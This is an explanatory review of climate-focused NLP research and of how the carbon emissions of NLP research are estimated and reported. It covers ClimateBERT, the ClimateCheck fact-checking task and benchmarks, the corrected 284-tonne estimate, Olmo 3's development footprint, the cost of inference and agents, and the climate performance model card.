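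Stede and Patz hope that such tools will help policymakers and activists respond faster when the debate shifts, which they say is possible but not guaranteed. An oil company's press office could use the same tools. Stede and Patz give a good reason to study the climate debate, but they describe no case in which such an analysis changed a policy.

### What climate NLP systems do

Much of the work since then has been on company and government documents that few people have time to read in full. Hershcovich's four co-authors built ClimateBERT, a language model for such texts, and also used it as the example for their reporting form. They started with DistilRoBERTa, a small general model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and continued its training on climate-related text. In this training, a program hides some of the words and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To make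 a working tool, researchers then train the model on a smaller set of passages that people have labelled.

*Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) describes CheapTalk, a dataset of company texts with five such labelling tasks. A model has to decide whether a passage is about climate, whether it presents a risk or an opportunity, whether it contains a commitment, how specific it is, and which part of an international reporting framework it belongs to. "We will cut our vans' emissions by 30% by 2030" is a specific commitment, while "we are committed to a greener future" is a vague one. An analyst can count the vague commitments in a report and treat a high share as a possible sign of greenwashing. Researchers still build models for such tasks. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) tests a newer one on nine tasks, including these five.

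Another kind of system looks for environmental claims, which are statements that a product, service or company is good for the environment. Dominik Stammbach and colleagues had experts label whether each of 3,000 sentences from company reports and earnings calls contained such a claim. A model trained on these labels can reduce a long report to a list of sentences worth checking. It can't tell whether the claims are true, so somebody still has to compare them with what the company does. Climate Policy Radar reports that, at the first ClimateNLP workshop, Diya Saha and colleagues improved on earlier systems by also giving the model information about style, such as vagueness.

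Other researchers extract climate targets from documents. For ClimateBERT-NetZero, Tobias Schimanski and colleagues collected about 3,500 paragraphs from companies, countries and regions. Experts labelled each one as a net-zero target, a target to reduce emissions by less, or neither. A model trained on these labels can find the paragraphs that contain targets in thousands of documents. A second program then has to extract details such as the year and the size of the cut.

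Real policy documents make this harder. Nupoor Gandhi and colleagues worked with California's climate action plans, which are messy PDF files, and tested current methods at each step of turning them into something a decision-maker could use. Tables are also a problem, especially when they have nested rows and columns. Lokesh Mishra and colleagues turned tables into separate statements, which are easier to compare between reports.

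Chatbots can also answer questions about such documents. Angel Hsu and colleagues evaluated ChatNetZero, which explains climate pledges, and found that experts tended to prefer longer answers from systems like ChatGPT, even when the extra words were "embellishing language", such as saying that a company is very aware of the importance of carbon neutrality. This suggests that user preference is an unreliable way to judge climate chatbots, since even experts can like an answer for the wrong reason.

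### Checking climate claims against science

Fact-checking has been tested in the most organised way. *The ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) describes a competition to check claims from social media against 394,269 abstracts of climate-related publications. Systems had to find the ten most relevant abstracts for each claim, and could then label each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. Ten teams submitted results for the search, and three of them also did the labelling.

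The winning team started with a fast keyword search that picked 5,000 abstracts for each claim. Several slower models then read the claim together with each of these abstracts and ranked them by relevance. To combine the rankings, the team used a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*k* + *r*ᵢ(*d*))

Here *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the rank model *i* gives abstract *d*, and *k* is a constant, often 60. With two models, an abstract ranked first by one and tenth by the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. An abstract ranked third by both scores 2/63 ≈ 0.0317 and is placed higher, so the formula favours abstracts that the models rank similarly.

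Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the top ten. The system found 66% of the abstracts that human annotators had marked as relevant evidence. Its labels had an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1, where a high score means that a program finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. The team had told Gemini to label at least 30% of the pairs as not giving enough information. This suited the test, where annotators had given nearly half of the pairs that label, but someone checking new claims doesn't know the proportion in advance.

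The organisers ran the competition again in early 2026 with nearly three times as much training data, but the results barely changed, according to *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026). On the same test claims, the best system put 44% of the relevant abstracts in its top five, compared with 45% for the previous winner, and its F1 score for labelling rose from 0.725 to 0.740. The scoring may partly explain this, because annotators can't read every abstract a system might find. The team with the worst official search score did best on an automatic measure of the abstracts nobody judged.

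Recognising refutation was the hardest part. One system labelled 39% of the refuting abstracts as supporting the claim, which in practice would mean telling people that a false claim had scientific support.

In 2026 teams could also classify claims by the kind of climate denial they express, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues could see which kinds the systems could refute. Systems did best with claims that the effects of climate change aren't bad, and worst with claims that climate solutions won't work or that the science is unreliable. Claims about solutions are often about economics or values, which an abstract may barely cover. And even with a better language model, an abstract by climate scientists won't change the mind of someone who thinks they're dishonest.

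The ClimateCheck competition also addressed the field's own energy use, as its organisers asked teams to measure theirs with a tool called CodeCarbon. The team that did best at classifying denial found that making the model reason at length used about 25 times as much energy as asking it directly for an answer. Another team beat the organisers' baseline on this task with a small BERT-type model, using a fraction of the computing power.

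In *Envisioning NLP for intercultural climate communication*, a paper at the 2024 workshop, Steven Bird, Angelina Aquino and Ian Mongunu Gumbula questioned the assumption behind all of this work that the task is to get correct information to people. They had held workshops on climate communication with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia. According to Climate Policy Radar's summary of the paper, they want NLP to help everyone in a conversation build a shared understanding, rather than only broadcast information.

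Even a more accurate translation of a climate report would be one-way communication, because the people who receive it have had no say in what it covers or which questions it answers. This argument applies less to tools that check company reports, whose users mostly share the reports' language and purpose. It matters most for chatbots and fact-checkers meant for the public, and the ClimateCheck claims are all in English.

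### How good are the models?

Kurfalı and colleagues built ClimateEval, a benchmark of 25 climate tasks from 13 datasets, and tested nine freely available language models on it. The models' average score, mostly measured by F1, was 0.45 with no examples in the prompt and 0.53 with five. They did well on multiple-choice questions when they were given a relevant passage, averaging 0.89. They did badly at picking out climate terms in scientific abstracts and sorting news articles into 20 subjects.

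Scores on the tasks that matter for checking companies were in between. The best score for spotting environmental claims was 0.85, while for net-zero and reduction targets it was 0.89 with examples and 0.60 without. Even deciding whether a company passage was about climate was hard, and no model reached 0.8.

Further training on climate text helped less than one might expect. ClimateGPT is a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on an additional 4.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of climate text. The smaller ClimateGPT scored on average 0.05 higher than the original without examples in the prompt and 0.01 higher with them. The larger one scored about 0.04 higher either way.

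Training a small model can still be worthwhile for a narrow task. In a paper at the 2025 workshop, Shafiuddin Rehan Ahmed and colleagues trained BERT-type models to find the passages in sustainability reports that answer a given reporting requirement. These models outperformed commercial models from OpenAI.

The ClimateEval scores probably understate how well the models people use in late 2026 would perform. Kurfalı and colleagues could not afford to test commercial models, and those they tested date from early 2025 or before.

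The datasets also have problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) repeated earlier work on eight climate tasks with 29 datasets. It found that models can do many of the tasks largely by spotting keywords, and that 96% of the datasets have annotation problems. Stede and Patz's question about what a program really measures therefore applies to NLP's own tests too, since a model may score well only because it detects the words "net zero", or score badly partly because the labels are wrong.

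### A step into the mainstream or a new niche?

The organisers of the second ClimateNLP workshop, held in Vienna in July 2025, accepted 22 of 35 submissions, two more than the year before. The speakers included Naomi Oreskes of Harvard and people from Germany's central bank and development agency, and there was an open discussion of what the field needs.

A third workshop does not appear to have taken place in 2026. In October 2026 the ACL's archive page, *Workshop on Natural Language Processing Meets Climate Change (ClimateNLP)*, listed proceedings only for 2024 and 2025. ClimateNLP's website still advertised the Vienna meeting, and its *Submission Guide* pointed to the 2025 submission pages. The series could resume, but the missed year shows how much a workshop depends on volunteers willing to propose it again.

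The organisers had invited work on energy-efficient models, but none of the 21 titles in the 2025 proceedings is about NLP's own emissions. At least four are about company sustainability reports, and others cover biodiversity, carbon credits and Italian climate journalism. Markus Leippold, one of Hershcovich's co-authors, helped to organise the workshop and gave its closing remarks, but it still focused on climate applications, and the debate about researchers' own emissions continued elsewhere.

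Nobody seems to have published a proper count of climate papers at the main conferences. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It counts papers in the ACL's archive from 2019 to 2025 in nine areas of social benefit, including the environment, and finds that some areas grew much more than others. But the archive includes workshop papers, so even a steep rise in environment papers could come largely from the ClimateNLP workshop.

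Some climate papers have passed ordinary conference review. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2021) published *Automatic Classification of Neutralization Techniques in the Narrative of Climate Change Scepticism* in the main proceedings of NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, three years before the first workshop. The papers by Luo and colleagues and by Calamai and colleagues appeared in Findings, a companion series for papers that pass the main conferences' review but aren't selected for the main programme. Main-conference reviewers therefore don't reject climate work on principle, but three papers are too few to show how often they accept it.

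ClimateNLP is a niche for now, with about twenty papers a year in a large field. It could still become a way to bring climate into the mainstream, since clinical NLP also started small and now has its own review area. ClimateCheck may reach more people who have no special interest in climate. Its organisers ran it both times at workshops on processing scientific documents, where researchers who came to work on search or fact-checking worked on climate claims.

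## How large is the climate cost of research, and how is it calculated?

ClimateBERT, the climate language model, is a convenient example of what NLP research emits, because Hershcovich and colleagues published the numbers behind it. They multiply three quantities:

emissions (g CO2e) = computing time (hours) × power (kW) × carbon intensity (g/kWh)

One of the project's four final models trained for about 8 hours on a server in Germany. At an assumed server power of 0.7 kW and an assumed carbon intensity of 470 g/kWh for German electricity, the training emitted 8 × 0.7 × 470 = 2,632 g, or 2.63 kg. All the experiments together took an estimated 288 hours, which gives 94.75 kg. Even if each of the four final models took 8 hours, they would account for only 11% of the total.

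The same formula gives the emissions from using ClimateBERT. The server processed 100,000 passages in 0.187 hours, which works out to 0.62 mg of CO2e per passage. Users would have to run about 150 million passages through the model to emit as much as the experiments did.

The power figure doesn't quite match the hardware. Hershcovich and colleagues list two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in machine learning) at 230 watts each and add 120 watts for everything else, for a total of 0.58 kW. At that power, the final model emitted about 2.2 kg and the whole project about 78.5 kg, or 17% less than published. They also think 288 hours is probably too high. The published figure of 94.75 kg is therefore far more precise than its inputs allow, and "under 100 kg" would be safer. They say they value transparency over accuracy here, and the difference seems unlikely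 to affect any decision.

### What the short formula leaves out

Data centres also use electricity for cooling and for distributing power. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the US average at 1.59 in 2020 and Google's data centre in Iowa at 1.11. They include it in their formula for energy:

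kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

With a PUE of 1.2, ClimateBERT's 0.58 kW becomes 0.696 kW, almost exactly the published 0.7 kW. Hershcovich and colleagues don't mention any overhead, so this may be a coincidence. At the US average, the project's total would be about 125 kg.

Memory, fans and network equipment inside the servers use power too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the power of the GPUs alone, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.2. Together the two factors come to 2.09, so on such a system a researcher who reports only the GPUs' power draw counts less than half of the electricity used.

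Making the hardware also causes emissions, usually called embodied emissions. The standard approach is to spread them over the hours a chip is likely to work:

total emissions = electricity (kWh) × carbon intensity + GPU-hours × embodied emissions per GPU-hour

Morrison and colleagues assume that a GPU lasts four years and that its manufacture adds 0.013 kg of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour (one GPU working for an hour). If the same rate applied to ClimateBERT's two GPUs, their 576 GPU-hours would add 7.5 kg.

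Estimates of emissions from manufacturing hardware vary widely. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, attribute 3,300 tonnes of these emissions to the 57 million GPU-hours they estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is 0.058 kg per GPU-hour, more than four times the other figure, perhaps partly because they model whole servers. Manufacturing accounts for a median of 23% of training emissions across the models they studied, but 4% of the total for Morrison and colleagues. GPU makers don't publish the data needed to resolve the disagreement. Manufacturing's share is largest where electricity is clean, and reaches 58% for one model.

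Carbon intensity is the most disputed input because companies and grid operators calculate it differently. In December 2020, the grid around Google's Iowa data centre emitted an average of 478 g/kWh. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, subtracted the clean energy Google had bought on that grid in the same hours and got 80 g/kWh. They also wrote that the remaining impact of training at Google was zero, because the company bought enough renewable energy over a year to match its data centres' use. That zero reflects Google's energy contracts and does not show how much electricity the training used.

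Online calculators fill in some of these inputs for researchers who can't measure them. When Patterson and colleagues compared two calculators with their own measurements, before counting clean-energy purchases, the calculators' estimates ranged from about half the measured value to 2.4 times that value.

### The 284-tonne figure and its correction

Much of the public debate goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. In 2019 Strubell and two colleagues ran several well-known models for up to a day each, recorded the power the processors drew, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported. They converted the result to emissions using a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of US electricity. They estimated that one training run of BERT base, then a leading language model, emitted 1,438 pounds (652 kg) of CO2e. Their estimate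 for a large version of the Transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, was 87 kg.

The figure that became famous was far larger, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), or about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. It is for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many variants of a model to find a better design. Researchers at Google had used such a search to improve the Transformer and called the result the Evolved Transformer.

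Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct the search from its published description, which gave a total of 979 million training steps. They assumed that each step required as much computation as a step in training the full-size model, so the search would have taken a machine with eight GPUs 274,120 hours. At 1.515 kW and a PUE of 1.58, this comes to 656,347 kWh.

The assumption was wrong. Three of Patterson's co-authors had run the search, and they knew that it had trained models on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best designs. This error alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre were also about five times as efficient as the equipment Strubell and colleagues had assumed. The actual search used 200 chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes. The estimate was 88 times higher.

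The correction came from the company that ran the search, but Patterson and colleagues give all the inputs, so anyone can check the arithmetic: 200 chips × 0.208 kW × 163 hours × 1.10 × 0.431 kg/kWh = 3.2 tonnes. They don't blame Strubell, who made suggestions for their paper, and accept that the original description made the substitute task easy to miss. They conclude that researchers should measure and publish their own energy use so that nobody has to guess it afterwards.

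Some later papers misattributed the old figure. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* reports that some papers took it for the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer, which are only 2.4 kg on Google's hardware. *ML-EcoLyzer* (Miñoza, Laylo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 284,000 kg to tuning BERT-large. The 2019 paper contains no estimate for BERT-large, and its estimate for BERT base is more than 400 times smaller.

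In 2019, Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of a complete NLP project, a system for analysing sentence structure that had won a best paper award at EMNLP. Over 172 days, its developers ran 4,789 training jobs, which used 27 years of GPU time and emitted about 36 tonnes. Training the system once emits about 18 kg, roughly 2,000 times less. This less famous result is based on the project's own records, so the mistake about the architecture search doesn't affect it.

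### What developing a model emits now

For *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. They recorded the power of each GPU at intervals of less than a second, and used a carbon intensity of 332 g/kWh from the company that supplies the cluster in Texas. The total came to about 4,251 tonnes:

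| Part of the work | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Experiments, failed runs and tests of settings | 2,757 |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 |
| Making the hardware | 172 |

The final runs account for 15% of the emissions. Development took 82% of the GPU time on the Texas cluster, compared with about half for an earlier set of models that Morrison had studied with other colleagues. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages training now has. After learning to predict text (pretraining), a model trains further on selected data, and then learns from sample answers, from preferences between answers and from trial and error. Each stage has its own settings to test. Development took 68.5% of GPU time in pretraining but 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of data.

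Each size of Olmo 3 comes in two versions, one that answers directly and one that first writes a long chain of reasoning. After the training stages that the two versions share, training the larger reasoning model took 17 times as much electricity as training its counterpart, about 98,000 kWh compared with 5,700 kWh. Nearly all the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces what worked. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took 87% of the electricity for these last stages.

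Training the model to reason added about 6.5% to the 1.5 million kWh that the shared stages had already used, so the 17-fold difference is less dramatic than it sounds. The experiments behind that training used more energy. When Morrison and colleagues included them, reinforcement learning accounted for 17% of all GPU time on the cluster.

Some of these numbers depend on estimates and assumptions as well as power measurements. The team estimated the data centre's overhead instead of metering it. It generated the artificial data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, and assumed 200 watts per processor. The 675-tonne figure also appears to use the Texas cluster's overhead and carbon intensity. Some experiments will presumably help with later models, so attributing all their emissions to Olmo 3 may slightly overstate its share.

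Development's large share doesn't seem unique to Olmo. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10–23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies.

### Did training emissions level off?

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), by Patterson and colleagues, responded to fears that emissions would keep rising. Its argument starts from the rapid fall in the resources needed to reach a given result. Two years after the Transformer appeared, a researcher following best practices in choosing the model, chips and data centre could match its quality with 1/65 of the emissions. By 2021 another design, Primer, reached that quality 4.2 times as fast as the original Transformer.

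Morand and colleagues offer a way to test the forecast. They estimated the training emissions of 234 models released between 2013 and 2025, taken from a database of notable AI systems kept by the research group Epoch AI. For 131 of them they multiplied the reported training time by the number of GPUs. For the other 103 they worked backwards from the amount of computation:

GPU-hours = training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per hour × 0.27)

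The calculation uses 0.27 because the GPUs had typically worked at about 27% of their advertised speed. Energy use, carbon emissions and the use of scarce metals all rose exponentially over the period.

Chips became much more efficient, as Patterson and colleagues expected, but the models trained on the most efficient chips also used the most energy, because developers used the savings to train larger models. Cleaner electricity wouldn't have stopped emissions from rising either. Morand and colleagues repeated the calculation as if carbon intensity had fallen by 25% a year from 2019 onwards. By 2025, each kilowatt-hour would have caused only 18% of its 2019 emissions (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18), but the footprint of new models would still have risen.

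Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, Morand and colleagues estimate about 12,200 tonnes from electricity alone, 22 times as much, and 15,000 tonnes when the hardware is included.

The plateau had not arrived by 2025. The forecast correctly predicted efficiency gains but not how people would use them, since few developers wanted to train a 2017 model more efficiently. A plateau could still come, but these data show no sign of one.

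The test is limited because its database favours models that advanced the field, which are often the largest, and many of its inputs are estimates. For BLOOM, a model trained in France, the method gives 220 tonnes, while published estimates are 50 to 80, because it assumed dirtier electricity. Errors of that size matter little when growth is exponential. A rebound effect is harder to show, because efficiency must have caused the growth. Morand and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with a rebound effect, and companies might have trained larger models even without efficiency gains.

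### The cost of using someone else's model

Many researchers no longer train anything. They send text to a company's model and pay by the token, without knowing what hardware it runs on. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, recommend estimating the computation with a formula from earlier work on how language models scale:

FLOPs = 2 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count toward the computation. The tokens include both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

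McGinness and colleagues apply this to a news story that an OpenAI engineer had processed 210 billion tokens in a week. Companies rarely disclose the number of active parameters, so they assume 50 billion, roughly the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with similar benchmark scores. The calculation then goes as follows:

- 2 × 50 billion × 210 billion = 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs
- At 6.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per kWh, this takes about 3,100 kWh.
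- At 0.384 kg/kWh, it emits about 1,200 kg of CO2e.

This estimate is probably too low, because the conversion to kilowatt-hours relies on the chip maker's published figures and leaves out idle capacity, the rest of the server and cooling. If the chips ran at 27% of their peak speed, as in the training runs above, and still drew full power, the total would be about 4.4 tonnes. The overhead factors from the Olmo 3 cluster would raise that to about 9 tonnes.

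Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The model might have 20 billion active parameters or 200 billion. The formula also ignores the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. But providers often store the results of processing a text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. McGinness and colleagues describe the method as accurate to within an order of magnitude, which seems about right.

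Even so, a researcher can use it to judge whether an experiment's emissions are large enough to worry about. An experiment with 100 million tokens would emit about 0.6 kg by their method, or 4 to 5 kg with the larger allowances. Both figures are well below ClimateBERT's total, and probably still would be if the number of parameters were off by a factor of three.

### When agents run the experiments

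An AI agent usually processes many more tokens than a model answering a single question, because it works in steps and takes its earlier steps into account at each new one. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its record, which ends up 100,000 tokens long. If the model rereads the whole record at every step, it processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, McGinness's method gives about 14 g of CO2e for the task.

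A researcher who tests five versions of the agent on 1,000 such tasks would emit about 72 kg without training a model, close to the total from all the ClimateBERT experiments. If the provider stored the earlier work, the same tests would emit about 3 kg. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent's design and the provider's software can affect emissions more than the size of the model does.

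In research that uses language model agents, most of the emissions come from inference, so a report on training time would miss them. McGinness and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and 17% fell under "agentic frameworks". Their definition covers any use of a language model for reasoning or completing a task, so fewer papers may have used agents in the stricter sense.

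Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of GPUs generated attempts at problems and another used them to update the model. The GPUs doing the updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for more attempts. Generating attempts is the same computation as answering users, so most of this training was inference.

Agents can also start training runs. Morrison and colleagues expect systems that automatically try out training recipes to further increase the climate impact of model development. Emissions from the agent's inference would then add to those from training, and a project's total would depend on how many experiments the agent is allowed to run.

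### Is research too small to matter?

A common objection to calculating the emissions of research is that they are negligible. Flights are a useful comparison because researchers often fly to conferences. Patterson and colleagues use a figure of 1.2 tonnes of emissions for one passenger's return trip between San Francisco and New York, and a return flight between continents usually emits more.

| Work | What the figure covers | CO2e (tonnes) | Passenger return trips |
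|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateBERT | All experiments | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BERT base | One training run | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | Architecture search | 3.2 | 3 |
| Sentence-analysis system | Whole project | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-3 | Final training run | 552 | 460 |
| Olmo 3 | Whole development, with hardware | 4,251 | 3,500 |
| GPT-4 | Final training run, with hardware | 15,000 | 12,500 |

The objection is correct for a project like ClimateBERT. If one team member flies across the United States to present the paper, the trip emits about thirteen times as much as all the computing, so travel is the first place to look for reductions. Hershcovich and colleagues mention an assessment of an Arabic language model that did count researchers' travel, along with data storage.

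The objection does not hold for Olmo 3, which is also research. Its development emitted about as much as 3,500 passengers on that route, or 24 full aircraft. The 2018 sentence-analysis project shows that the work for even a single academic paper can produce the emissions of 30 passengers.

A few large projects therefore probably account for most of the field's emissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,285 papers for its main track in 2025. If every one of them had emitted as much as ClimateBERT, the total would be about 500 tonnes, less than the final training run of GPT-3 and less than an eighth of the total for Olmo 3. If just one paper in twenty had emitted as much as the sentence-analysis project, they alone would have emitted about 9,400 tonnes. Nobody knows how emissions are actually distributed across papers, because so few report their energy use. But if most projects are small, asking all researchers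 equally to use less energy would save little.

Research also uses little electricity compared with the data centres of a large company. Patterson and colleagues found that training four of Google's large language models took less than 0.005% of the 12.2 terawatt-hours that the company used in 2019, though they counted only the final training runs. If development took up as large a share as it did for Olmo 3, the total would be five or six times higher, but still below 0.03%. The whole development of Olmo 3 used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to 0.1% of Google's electricity use in 2019.

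These percentages depend on what counts as research. If the estimate from company finances is right, three leading AI companies devote between 77% and 90% of their spending on research computing to experiments and other development work, similar to the work behind Olmo 3. Academic NLP may be a negligible source of emissions while research that includes this company work is a large one. If a company runs thousands of experiments before each release, it can't dismiss their emissions as negligible.

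Research also affects emissions that don't appear in its own total, because companies run the designs that researchers develop. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 80–90% of machine learning computing around 2019. Suppose a model uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use. A new design that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy for use by 20% lowers the total from 100 to 92. Overall emissions would fall slightly if people didn't use the model more, even though the researchers who found the design would report higher emissions.

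## What should a paper disclose about its climate impact?

Hershcovich and colleagues published the computing time, power and location behind ClimateBERT's emissions as well as the total, so anyone can check the arithmetic. They proposed that other NLP researchers do the same on a short form, the climate performance model card. Researchers already used model cards to describe their models and data, and some conferences invited statements on ethics or wider impact, but these cards and statements dealt mainly with social issues.

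The climate card has eleven items. The first five form a minimum card, and the extended card adds the other six.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 1. Whether the model is public | People who can download a model don't have to train it again |
| 2. Training time of the final model | Shows what one training run takes (the longest, if there are several final models) |
| 3. Time for all experiments | Brings discarded runs into the total and encourages restraint in testing settings |
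| 4. Power of the processors | Converts hours into electricity |
| 5. Location | Identifies the grid that supplied the electricity |
| 6. Carbon intensity at that location | Converts electricity into emissions |
| 7. CO2e from training the final model | Gives the emissions of a single run |
| 8. CO2e from all experiments | Gives the emissions of the whole project |
| 9. Average CO2e for processing one sample | Helps users estimate what running the model will emit |
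| 10. Expected positive environmental impact | Leaves room for benefits as well as costs |
| 11. Comments | Warns of figures that are probably too high or low, and suggests ways to save energy |

Readers can estimate a project's emissions by combining the information on the minimum card with the carbon intensities that public agencies publish. Researchers can therefore fill in the card even if they have never calculated emissions themselves.

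For item 4, authors can add up the thermal design power of their processors. Manufacturers publish this figure, which is the heat that a chip's cooling must be able to remove at full load. If the graphics processors do most of the computation, authors may leave out the others. Under "Comments", the ClimateBERT team suggested reducing the model's emissions by pruning, which means removing parts of a network that contribute little.

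Item 9 depends on what counts as a sample, which for ClimateBERT was a passage of text. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (Eimler, Erle and colleagues, 2026) recommends a unit that users understand, such as emissions per question or page graded for an automatic grading system.

### Why publish a rough figure?

Item 3 is the hardest to fill in, because researchers may disagree about when a project began and which runs count as experiments. Hershcovich and colleagues still want an estimate with a stated margin of error. They designed the card for people who know little about their hardware, and they expect that many who can't give an exact figure would give none if the card required one. A stated margin also discourages readers from relying too much on the number.

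This is a good argument when projects differ enormously. If ClimateBERT's total were wrong by a factor of two, the true figure would be between about 50 and 190 kg, still tiny compared with the 4,251 tonnes for Olmo 3. But a rough figure is little help in choosing between two methods whose energy use differs by 20%. Hershcovich and colleagues accept that the card is less precise than existing measurement tools and that this could make it less useful for decisions.

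The 284-tonne estimate for Google's architecture search was 88 times too high. The people who ran the search could have made a much better guess in a few minutes, which is another reason for papers to publish rough figures.

### Principles from company accounts

Many companies calculate their emissions according to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used reporting standard. Hershcovich and colleagues adapted its five general principles for research:

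- Relevance: the figures should reflect the climate effects of training, testing and using the model, and help people inside and outside the research group to make decisions.
- Completeness: authors should fill in every item or explain why one is missing, what data they would need, and how they will deal with the gap in future.
- Consistency: authors should use the same methods each time, so that others can compare results over the years. They should use existing tools or explain why they didn't.
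- Transparency: authors should give their assumptions, methods and data sources, so that independent researchers can reproduce the figures.
- Accuracy: the figures should be good enough to base a decision on. Authors who doubt them should publish them anyway and say how confident they are.

Where the last two conflict, Hershcovich and colleagues put transparency first. Their own card shows why. Its power figure doesn't match the hardware they list, but listing the hardware lets readers notice and correct the mismatch.

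The comparison with companies works less well for consistency and accountability. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promises because it reports on the same organisation every year, whereas a paper comes out once, and its authors may work at different universities by the next project. The Protocol's guidance for companies covers plans to reduce emissions and outside checks of the figures, but the card has no item for either.

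Hershcovich and colleagues borrow the terms scope 1, 2 and 3 from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol but use them differently. In the Protocol, scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own boilers, scope 2 means emissions from the energy it buys, and scope 3 means emissions from its suppliers and customers. Hershcovich and colleagues use scope 1 for a paper's experiments, whose emissions come mostly from bought electricity. Their scopes 2 and 3 cover ways other people might use the work to reduce emissions. A university that copied these numbers into its own accounts would list the electricity under scope 1 instead of scope 2.

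Universities could still provide some of the missing accountability. Hershcovich and colleagues hope that institutions will use the cards in their own climate reports, and mention that ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich intended to add computing to their figures for energy and flights. Unlike researchers publishing a single paper, a university can set a target and report on it every year.

### How not to use the card

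Hershcovich and colleagues ask reviewers not to judge the quality of research by its climate performance model card. The value of a paper may become clear only months or years later, so at submission nobody can work out its contribution per kilogram of CO2e. Judging by emissions would also disadvantage researchers with older, less efficient hardware.

Tests on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, show how large this disadvantage could be. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran typical experiments on several computers and used a smart plug to measure the electricity consumed. Emissions from the same experiments varied by a factor of up to 10 depending on the hardware, and up to 12 depending on the location. A reviewer who preferred the paper with lower emissions might only be rewarding a newer computer or a cleaner grid.

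The rule is harder to apply than it seems, because Hershcovich and colleagues also want researchers to evaluate models, including in benchmarks, by climate performance as well as accuracy. A paper whose main result is a more accurate model would then look worse if the model used far more energy. The two positions are compatible if reviewers compare methods' energy use on the same hardware and don't mark a paper down for its total emissions.

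Carbon offsets are payments for projects elsewhere, such as planting trees, that are supposed to make up for one's own emissions. Researchers may pay for such projects but shouldn't report that the payments cancel out their emissions. A team that emitted 95 kg and then paid for trees should still report 95 kg. Hershcovich and colleagues argue that climate goals require actual reductions, and that offsets, particularly from tree planting, can delay investment in cleaner technology.

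Even within a single project, a paper should not present a relative gain in efficiency as an absolute gain for the climate. Suppose a new method cuts the electricity for a training run from 10 kWh to 6 kWh, a 40% reduction. If the team had planned 50 runs with the old method but does 100 with the new one, the project uses 600 kWh instead of 500. The paper should report both the reduction per run and the project's total electricity use.

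### Tools that calculate the figures

Hershcovich and colleagues recommend using software for the calculation but warn against trusting it blindly. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, examined how seven tools worked, including these four:

| Tool | How researchers use it | Source of the power figure | Allowance for data-centre overhead (PUE) |
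|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 calculator | Fill in a web form | Rated power of the GPU at full load | None |
| CodeCarbon | Add it to their Python code | Readings every 15 seconds, or rated power if the main processor gives none | Cloud computing only |
| Carbontracker | Add it to their Python code | Readings every 10 seconds | 1.55 |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | Add it to their Python code | Readings every 10 seconds, counting only the experiment's share | 1.58, adjustable |

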